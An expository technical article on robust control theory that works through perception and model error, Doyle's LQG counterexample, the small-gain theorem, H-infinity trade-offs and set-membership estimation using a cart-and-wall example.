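# Bounding agent behaviour when perception is wrong: what robust control theory offers and how far it extends to learned agents

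## What can be guaranteed when an agent's picture of the world is wrong?

Robust control theory is the branch of control engineering that deals with systems whose behaviour a designer knows only approximately. It took shape from the late 1970s, although some of the mathematics for errors of limited size dates from around 1970. Its methods apply to agents, meaning devices or programs that sense their surroundings and choose actions, such as a thermostat, a driverless car or a warehouse robot that runs a trained neural network. An agent may act on wrong information. For example, a car may register a truck as 25 metres ahead when it is only 20. Robust control offers proofs that the agent's behaviour will still stay within limits, provided that its errors stay within limits of their own.

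### States, observations and errors

The *state* of a system consists of the facts about it and its surroundings that, together with the agent's actions, determine what happens next. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2006) introduces the idea with the classic example of planetary motion, where the planets' current positions and velocities are enough to predict where they will go, regardless of their earlier history. An agent usually has only *observations*, such as a position reading or a camera image from its sensors, and not the state itself. It may use past observations and actions to compute a *state estimate*, its single best guess of the state. To predict what an action would lead to, it needs a *model*, a mathematical representation of how the state changes.

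*Feedback* means that two systems influence each other. The controller (the part of the agent that picks actions) acts on the physical system, sensors measure the result, and the next action depends on the measurement. A thermostat, for example, compares the room's temperature with a set point and switches the heating on or off. Feedback can make a system much less sensitive to outside disturbances, but it also lets sensor noise affect the system's behaviour, as Åström and Murray point out. A wrong reading produces a wrong action, which changes the state and therefore the next reading. An engineer has to analyse the loop as a whole, because a sensor and a controller that each work well when tested alone may still behave badly together.

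An agent's information can be wrong in two ways. *Planning Under Uncertainty* (LaValle, 2020) distinguishes uncertainty about what actions will lead to from uncertainty about the current state, and notes that each affects planning differently. Uncertainty about the current state gives rise to *perception error*, the difference between the sensed state and the true state. The misread truck is a perception error of 5 metres. *Model error* is the difference between the next state that the agent's model predicts and the one that occurs. If the model predicts that the car will stop within 30 metres but it needs 38 on a wet road, the model error is 8 metres, however good the camera is. Measuring model error from the true starting state avoids counting a misread distance again as a bad prediction.

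Robust control does not help when the agent's goal is wrong, rather than its picture of the world. A car can register the truck correctly, predict its own braking correctly and still follow too closely, because its designers rewarded short journeys and forgot to penalise tailgating. The designer specifies the limits that the agent should respect, and the proof takes them as given. If they are the wrong limits, the proof shows only that the agent will stay within them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly lists "mistakes" and "misalignment" as separate areas of risk from advanced AI. Robust control can help with some mistakes but not with misalignment.

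### The form of a guarantee

Each guarantee in this field has the same shape: for all errors in a given set, a given property holds. Write $x_k$ for the state at step $k$, $w_k$ for the model error and $v_k$ for the perception error at that step. Let $X_0$ be the set of possible starting states, $W$ and $V$ the sets of permitted errors, and $S$ the set of acceptable states. A safety guarantee for a particular controller then reads:

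$$\text{for all } x_0 \in X_0,\ \text{all } w_k \in W \text{ and all } v_k \in V:\quad x_k \in S \text{ at every step } k.$$

The sets $W$ and $V$ are *error bounds*. The designer fixes one controller before the errors occur, and it must handle every combination of errors within these bounds. The controller can respond to its observations but is never given the errors themselves.

Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) gave an early statement of the problem in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*. They asked when a controller can keep a system inside a prescribed region at each moment, whatever disturbances occur within given sets. Their intended applications included chemical plants and spacecraft re-entry, where the state must avoid a critical region. When the controller can measure the state exactly, they give conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. If a starting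 state fails them, some permitted sequence of disturbances will push the system out of the region whatever the controller does. When measurements are corrupted, they give only sufficient conditions. Meeting these conditions still proves safety, but if they aren't met, a better controller or a sharper analysis might still succeed.

These results are proved about a model, and applying them to a machine requires one more premise. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) states this step as an implication. If the model satisfies the property, and the assumptions linking the model to the real system are true, then the real system satisfies the property in its actual environment. If an assumption fails, the theorem is still true of the model but no longer applies to the machine.

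Li and colleagues surveyed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and run-time safety checks for computer-controlled physical systems, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee. Assumptions about the model made up 53.8% of the labels assigned in the survey, and assumptions about sensing and perception only 8.5%. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because some papers include perception assumptions in a larger abstract model, where the count misses them. Assumptions included this way are hard to test. By contrast, one safety proof cited in the survey requires that at most $k$ measurements go missing in any window of $m$, which an engineer can check against a log file.

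Stating assumptions precisely also lets engineers divide the work. Under assume-guarantee reasoning, which *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) describes, an engineer lists the assumptions about each component's inputs and the guarantees about its outputs. Two components fit together if the guarantees of the first satisfy the assumptions of the second. For an agent, the most important guarantee is a bound on perception error. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a version of this called a perception contract, which assigns a set of readings to each state. The real sensor's readings must fall inside that set, at least in some stated range of environments, and the set must be small enough for the safety proof to work. Widening the set makes the first condition easier to meet but the safety proof harder. Earlier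 work built such contracts from data for camera-based lane keeping and for automated landing.

### Random, bounded or adversarial errors

What a designer can prove depends heavily on how they describe the errors, and there are three common descriptions.

When errors are random and the designer knows their distribution, the designer can guarantee averages and probabilities, such as the expected cost of a journey or the chance of leaving the lane within an hour. The time span matters because the chance of at least one large error grows with the number of readings. If a distance sensor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm, about 4.6% of readings are off by more than 20 cm, but the chance that 100 independent readings all stay within 20 cm is only about 1%. A bell curve also has no largest value, so no finite limit covers every error. Even the agent's knowledge of its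 own model then holds only with some probability. *Beyond Bounded Noise* (Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's parameters from data with unbounded random noise and obtains a set that contains the true parameters with high probability, whereas bounded noise would have allowed certainty.

The second description is "unknown but bounded". The designer specifies a set that contains every possible error, without claiming which errors are likely. The proof then covers every pattern of errors inside the set, including a sensor that reads 20 cm too long all day. *Learning the Uncertainty Sets for Control Dynamics via Set Membership* (2023) justifies the assumption for drones on the grounds that wind is the main disturbance and gusts have a practical maximum. The paper studies a method that learns a model's parameters by keeping every value consistent with the data and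 the bound. This set contains the true value whether or not the disturbances are random. The paper assumes randomness only to analyse how quickly the set shrinks as data accumulate, and leaves the rate without randomness as an open problem.

In the third description, an adversary picks the errors, knowing the state and what the agent has done so far. Bertsekas and Rhodes set up their problem as such a game, in which "Nature" and the controller move in turn. If a property must hold for every error in the set, the second and third descriptions give the same guarantee, because the proof already covers any sequence an adversary could choose from that set. The guarantees differ when the designer cares about an average, such as an agent's expected score in a game that also involves dice. Random errors partly cancel out over time, but an adversary can save its errors for the moments when they do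 the most harm, so the designer has to prove a minimum for the expected score under the worst choice of errors.

Whether uncertainty is described by a set of possibilities or by probabilities affects the agent's decisions as well as the proofs about them. *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models* (LaValle, 2020) gives an example with three actions and three possible states of nature. The worst-case rule picks the first action, whose loss never exceeds 1. If the states have probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, the second action is better on average, with an expected loss of −1. If the probabilities are 1/10, 4/5 and 1/10, the first action is also best on average. The probabilistic choice is therefore only as reliable as the probabilities, which may be little more than guesses when there are few data.

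LaValle's *Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model* (2020) illustrates a weakness of worst-case reasoning with a sonar that measures the distance from a robot to a wall. The sonar's specification may suggest a bound on the error, but occasionally the sonar misses its echo and reports an infinite distance. If the designer includes that case in the error set, the worst-case rule may treat the sensor as useless, but leaving it out produces a performance guarantee that will fail in ordinary use. Mathematics alone can't settle which errors the guarantee should cover, so someone has to decide, and making the proof easy is a poor reason for choosing a particular set.

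Many systems with learned parts combine statistical and set-based descriptions of error. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses data to find a high-confidence bound on a neural network's perception error. It then treats the bound as a set and uses known equations of motion to compute all the states the system could reach. The final claim about all reachable states therefore depends on the statistical bound being correct, and holds with the same confidence as that bound.

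### Possible states and probable states

The agent's record of where it might be also depends on whether errors are described as random or bounded. With random errors, the natural record is a *belief state*, a probability for each possible state given all observations and actions so far. With bounded errors, it is the set of states consistent with the observations and the bounds. In a second paper, on estimation, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) compared the two and explained that each record, under its own description of the errors, summarises all the information the measurements provide about the current state.

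A small example from LaValle's *Nondeterministic Information Spaces* (2020) shows the difference. A system has three states, 0, 1 and 2, arranged in a ring. The agent commands one step forward, and a disturbance may add one more. The sensor reports the state plus an error of 0, 1 or 2. Suppose the agent starts in state 0 or state 2, and its first reading is 2, which rules out neither. After the step it could be in any of the three states. A second reading of 3 rules out state 0, which would require an error of 3, leaving states 1 and 2.

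If, in the same example, both starting states, both moves by nature and all three sensor errors are equally likely, the belief state after the second reading gives state 1 a probability of 2/3 and state 2 a probability of 1/3. If nature instead adds 0 nine times out of ten, the probabilities become 10/11 and 1/11. The set of possible states is {1, 2} in both cases. An agent that must be certain of avoiding state 2 needs only this set, but one that can accept a 1/11 risk needs the belief state and an accurate nine-in-ten figure. A state estimate is a single guess, so it would be state 1 in both cases and would not show that state 2 is possible.

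### A cart and a wall

A cart on a straight track is about the simplest system with both kinds of error. Its state is its position $x$, in metres. At each step the controller commands a movement $u$, and the cart moves to

$$x_{\text{next}} = x + u + w, \qquad |w| \le 0.1.$$

The term $w$ is the model error, caused perhaps by wheels that slip or roll on a little. The controller cannot read $x$ directly. Its sensor delivers

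$$y = x + v, \qquad |v| \le 0.2,$$

where $v$ is the perception error. A wall stands just beyond the 10-metre mark, and the cart must keep $x \le 10$ at every step, for every $w$ and $v$ within these bounds.

Suppose the job is to get as close to the wall as possible. An obvious controller trusts the reading and commands exactly the distance that seems to remain, $u = 10 - y$. Substituting this into the equation of motion gives

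$$x_{\text{next}} = x + 10 - (x + v) + w = 10 - v + w.$$

The worst case is $v = -0.2$ with $w = 0.1$, which puts the cart at 10.3 m. For instance, if the cart is at 9.5 m, the sensor reads 9.3 m and the controller commands a movement of 0.7 m. The cart rolls 0.1 m too far and ends up 0.3 m past the limit. Both errors are within their bounds, so the guarantee fails for this controller.

The overshoot does not depend on the starting position, so approaching slowly and taking a fresh reading near the wall does not help if the last command still aims at 10 m. The cart passes the limit whenever $w$ is greater than $v$. If the two errors are independent, vary continuously and are symmetric around zero, this happens on half of all steps, even though the cart's average position after a step is exactly 10 m. If the errors are also independent from one step to the next, the chance that the cart stays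 within the limit for ten steps in a row is 1 in 1,024.

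## Why is the best estimate plus the best controller not enough?

The controller that drove the cart past its limit treated a sensor reading as the true position. This is a crude form of *certainty equivalence*, in which an agent takes the action that would be best if its state estimate were exactly right. Certainty equivalence is provably optimal for one important class of problems. Even for those problems, a sensor that reads slightly more than 1% too high can make the system unstable.

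### When acting on the best guess is optimal

The class is called LQG, for linear, quadratic and Gaussian. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, plus random noise. Both the noise and the sensor's errors follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The objective is to minimise the long-run average of a quadratic penalty, which quadruples when a deviation doubles.

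*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) describes the standard two-part solution. A *Kalman filter* estimates the state. At each step it uses the model to predict the next state and reading, then corrects the estimate by the difference between the actual and predicted readings, multiplied by a fixed filter gain. A *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR) then sets the action to the estimate multiplied by a fixed regulator gain.

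According to the *separation theorem*, a designer can work out the filter gain from the noise without considering the cost, and the regulator gain from the cost without considering the noise. Together, the two gains give the lowest average cost that any controller could achieve with the same readings. This works because the filter takes the controller's action as an input, so the action moves the true state and the estimate by the same amount and cancels out of the difference between them. Actions therefore can't make later estimates better or worse, and the controller can't lower the average cost by being cautious or by moving just to learn more.

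The cancellation requires a correct model of what each action does. The cart problem falls outside the LQG class for a different reason. A quadratic cost penalizes stopping 10 cm short of the limit as much as stopping 10 cm past it. But a wrong model can cause serious trouble even when the quadratic cost is exactly what the designer wants.

### Doyle's counterexample

When sensors measure the whole state exactly, LQR tolerates large modelling errors. MIT's lecture notes *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) give the guarantee for a system with one control input. The system remains stable, meaning that it settles down again after a disturbance, as long as the actuator delivers at least half the effect the model predicts. The effect can exceed the prediction by any amount. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that no such margins are guaranteed once a Kalman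 filter has to estimate the state.

The proof is an example with two state variables:

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + m\,u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v.$$

A dot means rate of change. Without control, both variables grow exponentially. The random disturbance $w$ has intensity $\sigma$, the sensor noise $v$ has intensity 1, and the cost is the average of $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$. The actuator's true strength is $m$. Both the filter and the regulator are designed for $m = 1$.

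For this system the optimal regulator is $u = -f(\hat x_1 + \hat x_2)$, where the hats mark estimates and $f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}$. The filter corrects both estimates by $d$ times the difference between the actual and predicted readings, with $d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}$. Apart from the effects of noise, the complete loop moves as a combination of terms $e^{st}$, where $s$ solves

$$s^4 + (d+f-4)s^3 + (df-2d-2f+6)s^2 + \big[d+f-4+2(m-1)df\big]s + 1+(1-m)df = 0.$$

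The loop is stable only if every solution has a negative real part, which requires every coefficient to be positive. Only the last two coefficients depend on $m$.

If $q = \sigma = 60$, then $f = d = 10$. The last coefficient is $1 + 100(1-m)$, which is positive only if $m$ is below 1.01. The one before it is $16 + 200(m-1)$, which is positive only if $m$ is above 0.92. Positive coefficients are necessary for stability but not sufficient, and the full test (the Routh–Hurwitz criterion) raises the lower limit to about 0.93. An actuator 2% stronger than modelled therefore makes this optimal design unstable, with deviations that double about every 16 time units. If the sensor measured both state variables exactly, the same regulator would be stable for every $m$ above 0.2.

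The upper limit is $1 + 1/(df)$, so larger gains make it tighter. With $q = \sigma = 996{,}000$, both gains are 1,000 and the loop tolerates an increase of only one part in a million. Doyle pointed out that engineers often raised $q$ and $\sigma$ hoping to make a design less sensitive. Both gains exceed 4 even when $q$ and $\sigma$ are small, so this design can never tolerate an increase of more than 6.25%.

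### Why a scale error is worse than noise

A scale error in the sensor has the same effect as an error in the actuator's strength. Suppose the sensor reads $y = (1+\varepsilon)x_1 + v$, so $\varepsilon = 0.01$ means it reads 1% too high. If we multiply the state variables by $1+\varepsilon$, the sensor is accurate in the new variables and the disturbance is slightly larger, but the actuator's strength is $1+\varepsilon$ instead of 1. The scale error takes the place of $m$, and in the example any $\varepsilon$ above 0.01 makes the loop unstable.

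Ordinary sensor noise can't do this to a linear system. Stronger noise makes the state fluctuate more, but the noise does not appear in the equation for $s$. A scale error in perception grows with the state, and the larger error may in turn make the state larger. The Kalman filter is designed for errors that are independent of the state, and it cannot detect a scale error.

Learning a controller by trial and error doesn't remove the problem. Venkataraman and Seiler took a version of Doyle's system that runs in 0.1-second steps, with the weight on the state and the disturbance variance both set to 1,000. The optimal LQG controller was stable only for actuator strengths between 0.9802 and 1.0007. They then treated the task as reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a controller to increase a reward, here the negative of the LQG cost. They searched from 30,000 random starting points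 and calculated the expected reward exactly, so a shortage of data can't explain the result. The best controller the search found had a cost 8.3% above the optimum and was stable only between 0.9633 and 1.0109.

They also tried two ways of making the controller more robust. Increasing the random disturbance made the margins smaller, because the disturbance enters from outside the loop and does not change how the loop responds. Multiplying the controller's commands during training by a random factor, for example one between 0.8 and 1.2, made the margins larger. Wider ranges gave larger margins but worse performance. The same pattern appeared in a simplified model of a flexible aircraft.

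### The small-gain theorem

The *small-gain theorem*, which George Zames proved in the 1960s, gives a general condition under which errors cannot build up around a loop. *Input–Output Stability* (Teel, Georgiou and colleagues, 2011) states it for two systems that feed each other. A system's *gain* here is the largest ratio of the size of its output to the size of its input. If both gains are finite and their product is less than one, finite disturbances produce finite responses.

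The derivation takes only a few lines. Let the systems have gains $g_1$ and $g_2$, inputs $e_1$ and $e_2$, and outside disturbances $r_1$ and $r_2$. Each input is a disturbance plus the other system's output. Writing $\|\cdot\|$ for the size of a signal up to some finite time,

$$\|e_1\| \le \|r_1\| + g_2\|e_2\|, \qquad \|e_2\| \le \|r_2\| + g_1\|e_1\|.$$

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives

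$$(1 - g_1 g_2)\,\|e_1\| \le \|r_1\| + g_2\|r_2\|.$$

If $g_1 g_2 < 1$, dividing by $1 - g_1 g_2$ gives a limit on $e_1$ that holds however long the loop runs. The same steps give a limit on $e_2$.

Under the controller that trusts each reading, the cart's next position is $10 - v + w$, so the gain from perception error to position is 1. If the sensor has a scale error $\varepsilon$ on top of its usual error of up to 0.2 m, the perception error is at most $|\varepsilon|$ times the distance from the origin, plus 0.2. The product of the gains is then $|\varepsilon|$, and in the long run the position can't exceed $10.3/(1-|\varepsilon|)$. The cart is therefore stable even with a scale error of 50%, in the sense that its position stays bounded. But stability doesn't guarantee that the cart stays within its limits, since a scale error of 1% raises the worst case from 10.3 m to about 10.4 m.

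To apply the theorem to a wrong model, an engineer treats the unknown error as one system and everything else as the other. In Doyle's example with $f = d = 10$, the error system takes the command $u$ and adds a push of $(m-1)u$. The rest of the loop responds to a constant extra push of 1 unit by changing its command by 100 units in the same direction. If the actuator is 1% too strong ($m = 1.01$), those 100 units produce another extra unit of push, which is enough to sustain the deviation indefinitely.

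Teel and colleagues explain that when a signal's size is measured by its energy (its square, added up over time), the gain of a stable linear system is the peak of its frequency response, the most it can amplify a steady oscillation at any frequency. Here the peak is 100, at frequency zero, so the theorem guarantees stability for any error smaller than 1%. This limit is exact for an actuator that is too strong but conservative for one that is too weak, since the loop tolerates a 7% loss of strength. The theorem uses only the size of the error, not its sign or timing, but it also covers errors that are nonlinear or change over time, which makes it useful for learned sensors.

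### H-infinity design and its price

Control theorists developed *H-infinity* design from around 1980. It addresses Doyle's problem by choosing a controller that keeps such peaks low. If the peak gain from the model error's output back to its input is below some number $\gamma$, the small-gain theorem guarantees stability for every stable model error with gain up to $1/\gamma$.

Changing one number in Doyle's example is enough to show the effect. The optimal filter corrects both estimates by 10 times the difference between the actual and predicted readings. In the table, the regulator and the first correction stay the same, and only the multiplier for the correction to $\hat x_2$ increases.

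| Correction to $\hat x_2$ | Peak response to an extra push | Stable range of $m$ | Average cost when $m = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (LQG optimum) | 100 | 0.93 to 1.01 | 8,000 |
| 20 | 9.1 | 0.71 to 1.11 | 14,300 |
| 40 | 3.2 | 0.51 to 1.31 | 31,800 |

Doubling the correction allows the actuator to be up to 11% too strong instead of 1%, but raises the value of the cost function by 79% when the model is right. The filter reacts more strongly to each reading and so passes on more sensor noise. Doyle suggested this type of remedy at the end of the 1978 paper, giving up some of the filter's accuracy for robustness. H-infinity design instead searches over all controllers for one that minimises the peak or keeps it below a chosen level.

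The method can also be described as a game against an adversary. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares three versions of the cost. The LQG cost is an average over random noise. The H-infinity cost is the worst that an adversary can cause with disturbances of limited average power. The third version, the one the paper studies, includes both random noise and an adversary. In one form of this problem, the adversary incurs a penalty of $\gamma^2$ for each unit of disturbance energy. If the penalty is very high, the adversary does nothing and the solution is the LQG controller. A lower penalty produces a more cautious controller, and below some value the problem has no solution because the adversary can increase the cost without limit.

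Lee and colleagues calculated how much average performance this caution loses when there is no adversary. When the controller sees the full state, their upper and lower bounds on the loss both shrink in proportion to $1/\gamma^4$ once $\gamma$ is large, so doubling $\gamma$ makes them about 16 times smaller. The upper bound is large when the actuators can barely influence some direction of the system's motion. In state estimation, it is large when some state barely affects the sensor readings. In a test with a single state variable, the extra estimation error grew as the sensor's response to the state became weaker. The upper bound followed the same trend but was too large by several orders of magnitude.

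The two difficulties make each other worse when the controller must both estimate and act. In one experiment, a controller balances a pole using visual feedback from a chosen point on the pole. The lower the point, the less the view reveals about the pole's motion, and the more average performance the controller must give up to be robust to wrong perception.

If the model is accurate enough, robustness may not be worth the performance it sacrifices. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) studies certainty-equivalent controllers, which estimate a linear model from data and then treat it as exact. When the model's parameters are wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, the extra control cost is at most proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. The bound for an earlier robust method is proportional to $\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ typically shrinks with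 the square root of the amount of data, 100 times more data cuts the first bound by a factor of 100 and the second by only 10. But the certainty-equivalent bound holds only for much smaller $\varepsilon$ than the robust one. This is consistent with Doyle's result, since the required accuracy depends on the system and may be extreme. A designer who can't show that the model is that accurate has good reason to choose the robust method.

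H-infinity design still doesn't solve the cart's problem, because it limits the energy or average power of deviations, which allows occasional large ones. For instance, if the squared deviation averages 0.01 m² over 100 steps, the cart could be exactly on target for 99 of them and a metre past it on the other. To keep the cart from passing the wall at any step, the controller has to account for every position the cart might occupy.

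## How can an agent track every state it might be in?

*Set-membership estimation* computes the set of possible states when errors are bounded. For the cart, this set is a stretch of track. For a system with several state variables, it is a region with one dimension per variable. *Recursive state estimation* (Schweppe, 1968) developed a version of the method with evasive targets in mind. Such a target can turn and accelerate only so hard, but nobody can assign probabilities to its manoeuvres. Later that year, *Sets of possible states of linear systems given perturbed observations* (Witsenhausen, 1968) showed that each new set follows from the previous set and the latest reading, so the agent can discard older readings.

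### Predict, then correct

Suppose the state moves according to $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + w_k$ and the sensor delivers $y_k = Cx_k + v_k$. Here $A$, $B$ and $C$ are known matrices, and the model error $w_k$ and perception error $v_k$ lie in $W$ and $V$ as before. Let $S_k$ be the set of possible states once the agent has the reading from step $k$. Two operations produce the next set:

$$\text{predict:}\quad P_{k+1} = (A S_k + B u_k) \oplus W$$

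$$\text{correct:}\quad S_{k+1} = P_{k+1} \cap \{x : y_{k+1} - Cx \in V\}$$

The prediction moves every state in the set as the model prescribes, then enlarges the resulting set to allow for every permitted model error. The symbol $\oplus$ stands for the *Minkowski sum*, which adds every element of one set to every element of the other. The correction keeps only the predicted states that could have produced the new reading. Bertsekas and Rhodes give the recursion in this form, apart from the control term, which only shifts the set.

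Suppose the cart's first reading is 5.0 m. The sensor can be off by up to 0.2 m, so the cart is somewhere in [4.8, 5.2]. The controller commands a movement of 1 m, which shifts the interval to [5.8, 6.2], and the model error of up to 0.1 m widens it to [5.7, 6.3]. The sensor now reads 6.15 m, which alone puts the cart in [5.95, 6.35]. The cart must be in both intervals, so it is in [5.95, 6.3].

How much a reading helps depends on the errors, and large errors can help the most. If the cart is at 6.3 m and the sensor reads 6.5 m, the two intervals share a single point, so the agent can deduce its exact position. If both errors are zero at every step, the set stays 40 cm wide. The set is never wider than 40 cm after a reading, because the sensor alone narrows the position to that width.

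### When no state is left

Suppose the second reading is 6.6 m instead of 6.15 m. The sensor's interval is then [6.4, 6.8], which does not overlap the prediction. No position is consistent with both readings and the bounds, so the set is empty and at least one assumption is false. Perhaps the wheels slipped by more than 10 cm, or one of the readings was off by more than 20 cm, but the empty set does not show which. A set that never becomes empty does not prove that the assumptions are true, because a sensor that reads 30 cm too long at every step would violate its bound without ever making the set empty.

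Suppose a Kalman filter processes the same readings, with noise variances that match errors spread evenly over the cart's two ranges. After the reading of 6.15 m, it estimates the position as 6.08 m, with a standard deviation of 9 cm. After the reading of 6.6 m, it estimates 6.33 m, again with a standard deviation of 9 cm. Under the stated bounds, the prediction and the reading each rule out 6.33 m, but the reported uncertainty does not change because the filter calculates it from the noise variances and not from the readings. An engineer can add a separate alarm for surprising readings, and the 6.6 m reading is about 3.5 standard deviations from its predicted value. But under a bell curve, a deviation that large is rare but possible, occurring about once in 2,000 readings.

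The two methods are nevertheless closely related. The Kalman filter is a special case of the Bayes filter, which updates a distribution by the rules of probability. Cong, Wang and Zhou (2020), in *Rethinking the Mathematical Framework and Optimality of Set-Membership Filtering*, proved that the set recursion has the same structure, with unions and intersections of sets in place of sums and products of probabilities. They also found that the recursion gives the smallest possible set if the errors and the starting state are "unrelated", a condition that earlier work had overlooked. This means that any permitted value of one can occur with any permitted values of the others. If they are related, the recursion gives only an outer bound, which contains all the possible states and perhaps some impossible ones.

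A sensor with a constant offset violates this condition. If the cart's perception error is the same at both steps, subtracting one reading from the other cancels it. Readings of 5.0 m and 6.15 m then mean that the cart moved 1.15 m on a command of 1 m, and the 0.15 m discrepancy exceeds the permitted model error. An agent that accounted for the constant offset would compute an empty set of possible states, whereas the standard recursion returns [5.95, 6.3].

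### Ellipsoids and zonotopes

An interval takes two numbers to store, but in several dimensions the exact set can have a complicated shape. If the starting set and the error sets are *polytopes*, the many-dimensional version of polygons, the set of possible states is also a polytope, and a program can in principle compute it exactly. But the number of faces may grow at every step until the calculation is too slow, so practical filters use a simpler shape that contains the exact set. Any guarantee that holds for every state in the larger set also holds for the true state, although the controller may have to guard against impossible states.

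Schweppe enclosed the possible states in an ellipsoid, which a centre and a matrix describe completely. For a system with six state variables, that takes 27 numbers. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) showed that the set of possible states is exactly an ellipsoid if a single limit applies to the total energy of all the errors, including the error in the starting state. The Kalman filter's equations then give the ellipsoid's centre and shape. Its size depends on the readings, because each reading that differs from the prediction implies that the errors have used up part of the allowed total.

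In practice, as the same authors pointed out, it is far more natural to limit each error at each moment, and then the exact set is generally not an ellipsoid. They found an outer bound by combining the separate limits into a weighted average. With equal weights, the cart's correction step becomes

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(x-6)^2}{0.3^2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(x-6.15)^2}{0.2^2} \le 1.$$

Every position that satisfies both limits also satisfies this inequality, but so do some others. The solution is [5.88, 6.33], which is 45 cm wide, while the exact set is 35 cm wide and the interval from the sensor alone is 40 cm wide. The best weighting in this case gives the prediction zero weight, which leaves the sensor's interval.

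An outer bound also makes the empty-set test less sensitive. For example, a reading of 6.505 m leaves no possible position, but the inequality with equal weights still has solutions. Bertsekas and Rhodes wrote that how close their ellipsoid is to the exact set is "a very difficult question to answer in general". Cong and colleagues note that the ellipsoid with the smallest volume can be extremely thin but unacceptably long, so some designers minimise the sum of the squared axis lengths instead.

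A *zonotope* is a set of the form

$$\Big\{c + \sum_i \xi_i g_i : |\xi_i| \le 1\Big\},$$

where $c$ is the centre and the vectors $g_i$ are its generators. Boxes and regular hexagons are examples. The prediction step is exact for zonotopes if $W$ is one too, since the program multiplies each generator by $A$ and appends the generators of $W$ to the list. The correction step is harder. A zonotope is symmetric about its centre, and a reading that cuts one corner off a square leaves a shape that is not. *Constrained zonotopes* solve this problem by adding linear equations that the coefficients $\xi_i$ must satisfy. They can represent both steps exactly, but the lists of generators and equations grow over time, so a long-running filter eventually has to shorten them and accept an outer bound.

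Small losses can accumulate because each approximate set is the starting point for the next. Suppose a system has two state variables and its state rotates by 45 degrees around the origin at each step, without any errors. A square of possible states turns but never grows. If the filter can store only upright boxes, at each step it must enclose the tilted square in an upright one that is $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide. After ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as the true set. A zonotope would have turned with the state without adding any extra states. Readings limit this growth only to the extent that they provide information about the directions in which the set is growing.

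### What a worst-case controller has to remember

In principle, the best action could depend on everything the agent has observed and done, and that record gets longer at every step. Bertsekas and Rhodes asked what summary of the record is enough for optimal worst-case control in *Sufficiently informative functions and the minimax feedback control of uncertain dynamic systems* (1973). Such a summary is the counterpart of a sufficient statistic in probability theory. Worst-case control of uncertain systems was then a young subject, which *Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional information state* (2023) traces to Witsenhausen's 1966 doctoral thesis.

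If an agent's goal is to keep within limits, it can plan using only the set of states it might be in, without the rest of its history, as long as past errors do not restrict future ones. Two agents with different histories but the same set then face the same possible future errors. Any plan has the same possible outcomes for both, so a plan that is safe for one is safe for the other. This does not hold for a sensor with an unknown constant offset, because old readings contain information about the next error. The agent can then treat the offset as an extra state variable and track the possible pairs of position and offset.

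What the agent has to track also depends on its objective. According to *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023), the set of possible states can replace the full record when the objective depends on the final state or on the cost at individual moments. To minimise a total cost over all steps, the agent generally also has to store the highest cost it may already have incurred for each possible state, because one state might be compatible with a low cost so far and another only with a high one.

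With a suitable summary, the optimal controller splits into an estimator that updates the summary and a rule that turns it into an action. *Robust Control of Set-Valued Discrete-Time Dynamical Systems* (Baras and Patel, 1998) derives such a split for nonlinear systems with persistent bounded noise. The result resembles the separation theorem for LQG problems, except that the controller needs more than a single best estimate. For example, the sets [5.95, 6.3] and [6.1, 6.15] have the same midpoint, but with the first the cart may be 15 cm closer to the wall.

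Bertsekas and Rhodes found only a limited class of problems in which the split simplifies the computation. One reason is that an action may affect what the agent learns as well as where it goes, for instance when a robot can see better from a different position. The cart avoids this problem because its sensor is equally accurate everywhere.

### Learning the model's parameters

The same procedure can narrow down an unknown model. Suppose the cart measures its position exactly, but its worn wheels move it $\theta$ metres for each metre commanded, with an error of up to 0.1 m either way on each move. The controller commands 1 m and the cart moves 1.05 m, so $\theta$ lies in [0.95, 1.15]. It then commands 2 m and the cart moves 1.86 m, so $2\theta$ lies in [1.76, 1.96] and $\theta$ in [0.88, 0.98]. Together the two moves leave [0.95, 0.98]. Because $\theta$ is constant, there is no prediction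 step to enlarge the set, and new data can only shrink it. The longer move is more informative because the error is smaller relative to the command, and a command of 0 m would give no information about $\theta$.

The usual alternative is *least squares*, which finds the parameters that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors and puts a confidence region around them. If the errors have a hard limit, the set can shrink much faster than this region. Suppose the cart makes $T$ moves of 1 m with independent errors spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. The expected width of the set is $0.4/(T+1)$, or about 0.004 after 100 moves, while a 95% confidence interval from averaging the same moves is about 0.023 wide. After 10,000 moves the widths are 0.00004 and 0.0023. The set shrinks faster because its bounds depend on the most extreme errors rather than the typical error. An error close to its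 upper limit puts the lowest possible value of $\theta$ just below the true value, and an error close to its lower limit puts the highest possible value just above it.

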